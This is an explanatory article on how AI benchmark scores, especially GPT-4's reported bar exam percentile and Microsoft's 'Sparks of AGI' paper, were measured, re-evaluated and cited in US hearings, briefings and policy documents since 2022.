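# AI Benchmark Claims in Legislative Testimony, Government Strategies and Summit Declarations since 2022

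## How AI test results reach lawmakers

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators, expert witnesses and governments have cited the test scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems as reasons to regulate the technology, invest in it, or build it before a rival does. Others have cited scores to argue that the alarm or excitement is misplaced. The scores come from professional exams, research papers and companies' announcements of new models. Perhaps the best known is the claim that GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, had outscored 90 percent of people who take the American bar exam. Later re-evaluations lowered that figure.

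Any such citation raises the questions of whether the speaker described the test accurately and whether citations like it led policymakers to pay more attention to AI's capabilities and risks.

### From a raw score to a comparison with people

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and treated each as a task and a metric that stand in for some ability. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school word problems. A model earns a point for each short answer that exactly matches the correct one, and its score stands in for "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

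A raw score means little to an outsider, so writers usually compare it with a human score, called a human baseline. They may convert it into a percentile, the share of a stated group of test takers who scored lower, or claim human parity, meaning that the system scores as well as a human baseline on a given test. All three comparisons depend on which people took the test and under what conditions.

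In an invented example, an AI system correctly answers 35 of 50 questions on a test of reading electrical diagrams. That score puts it at the 90th percentile among trainees retaking the test after failing it once, the 60th among trainees taking it for the first time, and the 25th among working electricians. If the average first-time trainee scores 33 and the average electrician 39, the developer can truthfully claim human parity by comparing the system with the trainees, and a critic can truthfully deny it by comparing the system with the electricians.

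Some researchers make the choice of baseline visible. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems predict events, has two human baselines for the same 200 questions. One is a group of 500 members of the public, recruited through a survey platform and Facebook advertisements, and the other is a group of 39 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. A system could beat the public but lose to the superforecasters, so a speaker citing its result would need to say which group it was compared with.

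In other cases, "superhuman" means better than a majority vote. SuperGLUE, for a time a leading test of language understanding, had ten tasks with a human score for each. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human score on six of those tasks came from 100 questions per task, with the majority vote of five crowdworkers taken as the human answer. Such a vote is often more accurate than the individual voters, but a specialist might have done better than all five, so it is hard to say whether the baseline was too high or too low.

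Small samples also make benchmark results uncertain. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, places OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the comparison uses only five people and 37 questions. The 95 percent confidence range, which accounts for both small samples and for variation between runs, extends from the 86th percentile to the 100th. For the older GPT-4.1, the best estimate is the 53rd percentile and the range is 0 to 91, which provides almost no information. Researchers rarely publish such ranges, and a speaker who quotes "the 98th percentile" will almost certainly leave them out.

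Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list common faults in comparisons between AI and people: small or convenience samples, different questions for people and machines, and no statement of uncertainty. They would prefer to rate AI systems against the world's population, which they estimate by asking a language model to extrapolate from existing samples. They report low errors when testing the method on groups whose results they already know, but it still replaces results from a small known group with estimates for a larger one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, offers the more modest remedy of disclosure. It asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, and what resources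 they could use.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. It forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high AIME score is therefore little evidence of how well an AI system handles large and awkward numbers. If a system solved 14 of 15 AIME problems, it would be accurate to report that result, but the claim that it "has mastered mathematics" would need other evidence.

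Of the 445 papers in the review, only 53.4 percent presented any evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. The papers appeared at leading research conferences up to 2024, so these figures do not cover companies' private tests of their own models.

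A test can even measure something other than what it is supposed to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same supposed quality ranked the models in the same order. The rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias score that developers report when they release a commercial model, so an official who reads it as a measure of fairness may be looking at a measure of general ability.

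The people who build a test decide which abilities count, how hard the questions are and when to retire it. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that these decisions shape the account of AI progress that investors, regulators and the public receive. A company whose systems write code well but judge their own errors badly has a reason to prefer a coding test.

### Who supplies the figures

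Developers supply many of the scores that reach politics, because they publish them when a new model is in the news. Other scores come from evaluators, including public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profit groups such as METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Academics publish benchmarks and re-examine other people's results. Advocates, such as campaign groups, think tanks and trade associations, mostly select from results that others have produced. Journalists then report the figures to people who don't read the studies.

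A company can fund the benchmark it is tested on. In December 2024 OpenAI promoted its o3 model partly on its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians with OpenAI's money. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that the two organisations did not disclose the funding until the launch, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They conclude that such conduct invalidates the idea of evaluation. That seems too strong, because undisclosed funding makes a score less trustworthy but does not show that it is false. Still, a legislator who heard only the o3 score could not have told from it that OpenAI had funded the test.

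### The routes into policy

Committee hearings are the most visible route, and who testifies depends first on who is invited. In the US Congress, the committee chair decides on most witnesses, although the minority party can call some. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Corporations supplied about 9 percent of the witnesses, and think tanks and universities about 8 percent. Committees turned to think tanks, universities and government officials more often when they were not yet considering a bill, and to trade associations, unions and membership groups more often when they had a bill to defend.

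*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six early AI hearings that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings were executives, from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nine witnesses are too few to establish a pattern, and a committee trying to understand a new product has good reason to call the people who make it. Still, companies could easily get their own test results into the record through this testimony.

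House rules generally require witnesses to file a written statement in advance and then limit themselves to a brief oral summary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The written statement has room for footnotes, sample sizes and a description of the human baseline, but the oral summary, which television and the next day's papers pick up, seldom does. Most House committees rarely put witnesses under oath, so the term "sworn testimony" is often inaccurate.

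The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that federal law punishes false statements to a congressional inquiry with up to five years in prison, whether or not the witness is under oath, but only if the statement is material and the witness made it knowingly and willfully. Testimony that is literally true but misleading is not perjury. A witness therefore commits no offence by repeating a company's percentile claim in good faith, even if it later proves wrong, or by giving a correct percentile without naming the comparison group.

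No one has the job of comparing a witness's figure with its source. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any position of trust, such as a directorship, in an organisation with an interest in the subject. The list in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) does not include who paid for a study that the witness cites. Committee staff may read the statement beforehand and draft questions about it, which is the best chance of catching an error. After the hearing, speakers may correct only grammar, typing and technical slips in the transcript, so a wrong figure stays in the record. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical matters until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues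 found that the committees that had relied most on expertise from within Congress then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than making up the loss from outside.

Remarks by members are checked the least. The US Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and correction depends on an opponent or a reporter who knows the study. Members also tend to drop qualifications. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the subcommittee that AI tools might one day help with problems such as curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing in the series, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. Leach interprets this as senators dropping the caution in industry testimony, which is plausible, though Blumenthal may have had other sources in mind.

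Governments also write background papers and strategies. Background papers brief ministers, legislators or summit guests and tend to cite sources, so an outsider can at least trace a score after publication. Strategies set out what a government intends to do. Ministries negotiate over the text, but mostly over money and responsibilities, and a test result may end up as half a sentence in the introduction. Both kinds of document take months to prepare, and tests can quickly become outdated. Esposito and Zhang note that AI systems passed SuperGLUE's human baseline within eighteen months of its introduction. Officials also use benchmarks in regulation, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes. There, a weak test can affect which systems a regulator considers risky.

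Governments bargain hardest over international summit declarations because every signatory must accept each line. Diplomats check the wording for political risk, and specific scores are easy to cut. The final text usually makes a general statement about the pace of AI progress, with the supporting evidence in a separate paper.

The last route is the findings clause, a list of factual statements near the start of a bill that explains why its sponsors think a law is necessary. Sponsors and their staff choose the findings, sometimes from material that advocates send them. The lawyers who help draft the bill focus on its legal form and have no duty to rerun the tests it cites. According to a Congressional Research Service (2021) guide to reading federal bills, general statements of purpose can help explain the provisions that follow but will generally not override their plain wording. A doubtful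 benchmark score in the findings will therefore rarely change what a law requires, although it may help win votes for the bill.

### Four grades of accuracy

The word "misleading" is too vague to distinguish the different ways a citation can be wrong. The four grades below use the invented electrical test as an example, on which the system answered 35 of 50 questions correctly.

| Grade | What the speaker does | Invented example |
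|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Keeps the result and its conditions | "It got 35 of 50 diagram questions right, a better score than 60 percent of first-time trainees." |
| Bare | Keeps the number only | "It scored at the 60th percentile." |
| Stretched | Draws a conclusion the test does not support | "It can do an electrician's job." |
| Wrong | Misstates the result | "It outscored 60 percent of working electricians." |

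The grades apply equally to people who warn about AI, promote it or dismiss it. "It missed 15 questions, so AI cannot read a diagram" is as stretched as the claim about the electrician's job. The grades describe the words used, not the speaker's honesty, which an outsider can seldom judge, or the quality of the test. If a witness faithfully cites a poor benchmark, the fault lies with the benchmark.

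### Attention and legislation

Policy salience is how much attention policymakers give an issue. Researchers measure it by counting mentions in debates, hearings or bills, or by surveying officials. It differs from legislative output, which is the laws a legislature passes. A parliament might hold forty hearings on AI in a year and enact nothing, or pass an important AI clause in a budget with little debate. Any bill that a member introduces counts towards salience, but it counts towards output only if it becomes law.

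All of these measures are imperfect. A count of mentions doesn't distinguish speakers who take a risk seriously from those who mock it. Ban and colleagues point out that committees also use hearings to promote their party's agenda, so hearings partly reflect what a chair wants the public to see. Surveys collect officials' views directly, but the officials who reply may be the ones who already care. And if attention rises after a famous test result, the result may have contributed little, because by 2023 legislators and their voters could open ChatGPT and form an opinion without any benchmark.

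## GPT-4's exam scores and what re-evaluation found

The claim that GPT-4 outscored 90 percent of bar exam takers comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023. The abstract describes "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" and gives one example, a simulated bar exam that GPT-4 passed with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The same sentence begins with the caveat that GPT-4 is less capable than people in many real-world situations.

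### The exams and how OpenAI ran them

OpenAI listed 34 results. They cover the LSAT and the GRE, which American universities use to select law students and postgraduates, and 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which school pupils take for university credit. They also cover science and mathematics competitions, programming problems and sommelier theory exams. The table compares seven with GPT-3.5's results. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

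| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0 to 7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd to 59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
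| Codeforces programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 scored near the top of human test-takers on some exams and near the bottom on others. It scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing and AP English Literature, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard LeetCode programming problems. OpenAI's figures support its claim of human-level performance on "the majority" of the exams, but the scores varied enough that anyone could promote or dismiss the model by choosing which exam to cite.

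Some of the percentiles are ranges because many candidates share a grade. About 15 percent of AP Biology candidates get the top mark of 5, so a 5 corresponds to a range from the 85th to the 100th percentile. OpenAI plotted the lower end of such ranges in its chart and called this conservative.

For most exams, OpenAI used recent past papers or practice papers that it had bought. For multiple-choice sections, staff usually adjusted their method on one version of a paper, then ran another version once for the final score. The prompt contained sample questions with model explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. It had one attempt at each written question. Where writing quality counted, one or two outside contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the answers. OpenAI marked the other written answers against the official rubrics. Staff then combined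 the marks using the best approximation they could find of each exam's real formula. For the AP exams, this was a set of score calculators on a public study website.

Exam questions, and perhaps their answers, may appear in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. To check for it, OpenAI stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three turned up. OpenAI then estimated the score from the remaining questions and reported the lower of that estimate and the original score. It found no contaminated questions in the bar exam, but it flagged 39 percent of the LSAT questions and both GRE Writing questions. Removing the contaminated questions did not generally lower GPT-4's scores, and its estimated LSAT score rose from 163 to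 169.

The method catches copied questions but can miss slightly reworded ones, as OpenAI acknowledged. The company also did not check the smaller dataset it used to tune the model after the main training. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training smaller models for the bar exam, adds that outsiders cannot verify the result because OpenAI has not disclosed how it built the training data. The zero for the bar exam is therefore good evidence against word-for-word copying but weaker evidence against looser copying.

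### How the bar exam score came about

OpenAI left the bar exam testing to collaborators at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and at Casetext, a legal software company. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes what they did. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Casetext, whose legal assistant CoCounsel ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). The company therefore had a commercial interest in a high score, but the team posted GPT-4's essays and the marks online for anyone to check.

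The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, takes two days and is scored out of 400 points. A section of 200 multiple-choice questions is worth 200 points, six essays are worth 120, and two longer tasks are worth 80. In the longer tasks, candidates use a supplied file of facts and law to write a document such as a memo. States that use the exam set pass marks between 260 and 273.

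For the multiple-choice half, Katz and colleagues ran an official practice exam three times with each combination of prompt and settings. GPT-4 averaged 75.7 percent correct, compared with 49.2 percent for ChatGPT and about 68 percent for human candidates. Random guessing would get 25 percent. GPT-4 beat the human average in five of the seven subjects, including contracts, where it led by 18 points, but trailed it in torts and constitutional law. The human figures for individual subjects come from students on the bar examiners' practice platform.

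The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. After some experiments, the team split each essay question into its parts and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. Two of the authors, a law professor and an attorney, then agreed on marks by comparing GPT-4's work with good sample answers published by state bar authorities. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the longer tasks. One of its worst mistakes was misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property law rule that many human candidates also get wrong.

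The team converted a mark of 4.2 out of 6, or 70 percent, into 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 points for the longer tasks. Adding 157 points for multiple choice gave a total of 297, one less than OpenAI reported. Real examiners instead rescale essay marks to match the multiple-choice scores of the same group of candidates, so a 4.2 might be worth somewhat more or less than 70 percent.

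### One score, several percentiles

Katz and colleagues mainly wanted to show that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam. Their March 2023 draft gave the percentile as an aside, in a footnote that compared the score with a chart from a recent exam and put it near the 90th percentile. OpenAI cited score distributions for other exams but not for the bar exam. No official distribution existed because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles.

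Eric Martínez, a law graduate who was then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to trace the figure's source. He circulated a draft in 2023, and a journal published the final version in 2024. Tech Brew covered it that year in *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* The most likely source he found was Illinois, which released percentile charts until it switched to the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

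GPT-4's percentile depends heavily on the month of the bar exam used for comparison. States hold the exam in July and February, and many of the people who fail in July try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. In the state's February 2023 exam, 35 percent of repeaters passed, compared with 62 percent of first-time candidates. Because repeaters do worse, GPT-4's score ranks higher among February candidates. On the Illinois chart for July 2018, almost the same score was at about the 68th percentile.

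Even in July, roughly 23 percent of candidates nationally are repeaters, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates alone. No chart exists for them, so he constructed a distribution by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, which is defined by its mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean).

The mean was the easier of the two. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Since examiners scale the written half to match, Martínez used the same figure for it, which gives 287.6 in total. For the standard deviation, he used New York's pass mark and pass rate. If x is the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the position on a standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates falls, then the standard deviation is

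σ = (x − μ) / z.

GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean for first-time candidates, and Martínez estimates that it falls at the 62nd percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, that percentile is about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation would be about 34 points. GPT-4's lead over the average first-time candidate is small compared with that spread.

Finally, Martínez compared GPT-4 with people who had passed the bar exam, since only they can become lawyers. On his assumptions, out of 100 first-time candidates, about 30 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. Excluding the 30 who failed, GPT-4 beats 32 of the remaining 70, or about 46 percent. Martínez gives 45 percent in his detailed results and 48 percent in his summary.

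| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates, estimated | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed, estimated | 45th to 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

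Every figure in the table comes from a single performance by GPT-4. The best comparison group depends on the claim. The July or first-time figure is closest to what most people would mean by "test takers", and a claim about lawyers needs the bottom row. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez made the same point at a New York State Bar Association event. Under the four grades, OpenAI's "top 10%" is a bare citation, because it has a real chart behind it but omits the comparison group. OpenAI made this worse by calling its percentiles conservative, since the February comparison was the most flattering one available.

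The bottom row also needs care because it excludes people who failed. Any score near the pass mark therefore ranks low, and a person who passed with exactly 270 would be at the very bottom. The 15th percentile fairly describes GPT-4's written work compared with that of successful candidates, but its written score was only about four points below the average for all first-time candidates.

### What Martínez could and could not reproduce

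The estimates so far are based on the reported score of 298. Martínez also tested the score itself, starting with the multiple-choice half. He repeated the procedure of Katz and colleagues with more settings, running 50 trials compared with their 18, and got 75.6 percent correct, compared with their 75.7 percent. The multiple-choice half of the original result is therefore well supported.

He then varied the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions right when he simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5 percent when he told it what kind of exam it was taking and supplied several sample questions with explanations. Among first-time candidates, those scores rank at about the 64th percentile and the 87th. The prompt can therefore matter about as much as the comparison group, and the better prompt put GPT-4 higher than the original test had.

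GPT-4's score on the written half is much less certain. Bar examiners receive training, follow a detailed guide for each question, and practise by independently marking the same 30 essays until they agree on what a given mark means. The two authors who marked GPT-4's essays were experienced lawyers, but they had no such guide and reported no such training. The marks given to the published "good" answers were also unknown, so comparing GPT-4's essays with them could not produce a precise score.

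Katz and colleagues anticipated much of this. They admitted that they could not replicate the official process, said that they had marked cautiously, and reported that colleagues who saw samples gave the same or higher marks. They were mainly defending the claim that GPT-4 passed, and their defence of it is convincing. GPT-4 finished 27 points above a pass mark of 270. The two authors would have had to overmark all the written work by an average of about 0.8 of a mark out of 6 to erase that margin.

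A percentile is far more sensitive to small differences in grading. Two careful lawyers could easily disagree by a quarter of a mark out of 6, which is roughly nine points on the written score. Martínez calculated that a written score nine points lower would drop GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on the written half. On the same bell curve, its total would fall from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd.

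*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* also criticizes the original paper for presenting only GPT-4's best performances. This criticism does not fit the multiple-choice half, where Katz and colleagues averaged their runs. It is stronger for the essays, because they tried several prompts and formats before choosing one.

### The jump from GPT-3.5

The best defence of the bar exam result is how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, regardless of its exact rank. Katz and Bommarito tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the exam in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) and found it about 17 percent behind human candidates. They predicted that a model would pass that half within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in less than three months.

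Martínez's corrections leave most of this gain in place because they lower GPT-3.5's percentile too. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 90th. The corrected figures are about the 1st and 68th among July candidates, and about the 2nd and 62nd among first-time candidates. The rise is very large in every comparison, at 60 points or more, and Martínez himself called it "undoubtedly impressive", as Alexander reported. The multiple-choice result does not depend on which human test-takers the models are compared with. ChatGPT scored about 24 points above random guessing, and GPT-4 about 51.

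Other exams gave similar results. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* covers three sittings of the German medical licensing exam, where students average 76 percent and need about 60 percent to pass. GPT-4 averaged 85 percent and passed all three, while GPT-3.5 averaged 58 percent and passed one.

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing or either AP English exam, which is one of Martínez's reasons for doubting its marks on the bar essays. But legal essays test knowledge of the law as well as style, so GPT-4 could plausibly have improved on them without improving in English literature. A legislator who was told in 2023 that AI had improved dramatically at professional exams within a few months would have been told the truth, even if the percentile quoted was wrong.

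### Whether the exam measures legal ability

Even a correct percentile would not establish how good a lawyer GPT-4 would make, because that also requires the exam to measure the ability to practice law (its construct validity). The Uniform Bar Exam includes multiple-choice questions, which are rarely part of a lawyer's work, and it covers general principles rather than the law of any one state. Human candidates must take it from memory. GPT-4 has no notes either, but Martínez compares its position to taking the exam with the books open because it was trained on so much text.

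The percentile may also overstate a model's skill, because states consider only whether a candidate has passed, which gives candidates little reason to aim much higher. Alexander quotes Martínez's analogy of a recruit who must run a mile in seven minutes and does not train to run it faster. If many candidates stop studying once they feel safe, their scores understate what they could do, and outscoring them is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

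A more basic problem is that human exams rely on assumptions about the people who take them. Katz and colleagues note that a typical candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education before sitting the bar exam. The exam can therefore be narrow, because examiners can assume that candidates have other abilities, such as holding a conversation with a client. They cannot assume this of a language model with the same score. The model may be better than a new lawyer at recalling rules and much worse at noticing that a client has left something out, so those other abilities would need separate tests.

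The review by Bean and colleagues showed that such gaps are common in AI benchmarks. The bar exam comparison closely matches the faults that Romero and colleagues list in comparisons between AI and people: the people and the model answered different questions, the human group was unrepresentative, and OpenAI gave no range of uncertainty. If a disclosure rule like the one in the STREAM standard had applied to exams, OpenAI would have had to state that it was comparing GPT-4 with February candidates, and the inflated percentile might never have spread.

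In the original study, Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might invent sources or misread facts, and they recommended that people check its work. They did not claim that it could replace lawyers. In 2024 a lawyer at a legal AI company told Tech Brew that language models were very good at summaries but often invented legal conclusions. Developers have long since replaced the models these judgments concern, and the systems of 2026 are far more capable. GPT-4's exam results, whether at the 90th percentile or the 48th, are therefore weak evidence of how well a current system would research a case or draft a contract.

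### How officials cited the exams

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page briefing for Congress published that June, was an early official use of the results that did not cite the percentile. It said that GPT-4 had improved on earlier models in "scores on simulated graduate and professional exams". This is accurate because it keeps the main condition, that the exams were simulated, and because improvement over earlier models is the finding that has held up best. The briefing also repeated OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 was not fully reliable, and suggested that Congress consider whether to support or require independent testing. It did not mention that the scores came from OpenAI and its partners, a fact that would have helped members see why independent testing might matter.

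Two months later, the same analyst gave Congress a rather different impression of benchmarks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) quoted the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, as saying that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal". Harris added that, according to the Index, large models were beating earlier systems on many tests. The quotation is accurate, but the Index had come out in April 2023 and mostly described the previous year. OpenAI had meanwhile reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which the best earlier system had reached 75.2. By August, a member of Congress who remembered only the word "marginal" would have been badly out of date.

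Chief Justice John Roberts also mentioned the bar exam in his annual report on the federal judiciary, dated 31 December 2023 (U.S. Courts, *Chief Justice Roberts Issues 2023 Year-End Report*, 2023). He wrote that, according to law professors, AI "apparently can earn Bs on law school assignments and even pass the bar exam" (quoted in Butterick, *Roberts on AI and the judiciary*). Roberts left out the conditions of the result, such as which model took the exam and who marked it, so the closest grade for his claim is "bare". He sensibly hedged with "apparently", and Martínez's work doesn't contradict him, because GPT-4 passed on any reasonable marking of its essays.

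Neither the June briefing nor the Roberts passage contains a percentile, so neither needed a correction after the re-evaluation. These two examples are too few to show how often witnesses and members repeated the "top 10%" figure in hearings. OpenAI, the source of the figure, declined to comment on Martínez's findings when Tech Brew asked.

Outside government, several writers got the details wrong, whether they were promoting the result, playing it down or correcting it. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, an article in the bar examiners' magazine, Oranje was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not achieved a perfect score. He also applied the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice half, when OpenAI had claimed it for the whole exam. Tech Brew described GPT-4's total score of 297 as its multiple-choice score, but that section is worth only 200 points. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar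 exam after all, MIT research suggests* placed GPT-4 at the 15th percentile of people taking the test for the first time. Martínez had put it at the 62nd percentile of that group overall and the 42nd on the written half. The 15th percentile was for the written half among people who had passed.

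## "Sparks of AGI" and the US Senate hearings of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of more than 150 pages. They thought that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. This was a judgement that senators could not check against a chart, as they could a bar exam percentile.

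### What the Microsoft researchers tested

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Microsoft researchers could use GPT-4 months before the public. Their early version handled only text, and OpenAI had not finished training it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers could send it prompts and read the replies, but they did not know everything in its training data.

Because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in any published benchmark, Bubeck and colleagues mostly invented their own and followed up on the answers, much as a psychologist might in an interview. The first version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, which described a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Bubeck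 and colleagues used "AGI" for a system with these abilities at or above the human level. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal, and that it might not meet rigorous scientific standards.

In one test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. It produced a crude but recognisable animal. When they removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it placed the horn on the head. They took this as a sign that a model trained on text had some grasp of what a unicorn looks like.

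Another task was to find a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on them. A third task was an updated version of a classic test of whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In it, Alice saves a photo in a shared online folder, and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder.

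The paper also included some ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4 solved 38 percent of 100 LeetCode programming problems at the first attempt, almost exactly the same rate as the site's human users. All the problems were published after the period covered by its training data. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the users on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones, where it still solved only about 11 percent. "Sparks of AGI" said that GPT-4 could potentially be hired as a software engineer. This stretches the result, since engineers spend much of their time on work that short puzzles don't test.

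Bubeck and colleagues openly reported GPT-4's failures. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 88, then wrote out the steps and arrived at the correct 92. On similar sums with single-digit numbers, it was right only 58 percent of the time when it answered at once, but nearly always when it wrote out the steps. It struggled to write a poem whose last line reversed the first, because it produced text word by word and could not go back. It also invented facts and did not learn from one conversation to the next. Planning and learning from experience are both part of the definition Bubeck and colleagues had chosen, so the gaps they acknowledged by calling the system "incomplete" were large.

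Critics mostly objected that nobody else could repeat the work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of language models, made this complaint two days later in *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?* (2023). Outsiders had neither the early model nor its training data, so they could not tell reasoning from recall. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were turning the research paper into publicity. Bubeck said in a talk that the model's unicorn drawings got worse as OpenAI trained it for safety, so a drawing from the public GPT-4 would neither confirm nor refute the paper.

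The objection is fair, but it weakens some of the paper's claims more than others. "Sparks of AGI" printed its prompts and the replies, and one good answer to an unfamiliar question is evidence that a system can sometimes produce such answers, but not of how often it does. The claim that GPT-4 came "strikingly close to human-level performance" needed success rates and human baselines, and the paper had neither for most of its tests.

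### An open letter and a senator's tweet

About a week after the paper appeared, it was cited as evidence in a political campaign. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter included the claim that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", with a footnote citing the Sparks paper and OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

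The letter's wording is faithful to the conclusion of Bubeck and colleagues, and "becoming" is if anything more cautious than their own phrase. But the wording overstates OpenAI's report, because "general tasks" leaves out both the report's limit to exams and its warning about real-world situations. Neither source cited in the footnote was independent, since both came from companies with a large financial stake in GPT-4.

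The letter also cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string together likely sequences of words without understanding them. The researchers objected that they had written about the harms of existing systems, not about machines that rival human intelligence. Their complaint was reasonable, because one of their main arguments was that people read too much understanding into fluent text.

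At almost the same time, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. He said that nobody had programmed it to do so, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then offered the knowledge to anyone who asked. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence was incorrect.

Mitchell went slightly too far, because nobody programmed chemistry into ChatGPT rule by rule. OpenAI trained it to predict text, much of it from the internet and some of it about chemistry. The ability was a by-product of that training, and its extent surprised even specialists. But ChatGPT did not decide to learn chemistry or seek it out. On the four grades, Murphy's account of the mechanism is wrong. The error matters because a machine that chooses what to learn would require different laws from one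 that learns from whatever data its makers give it.

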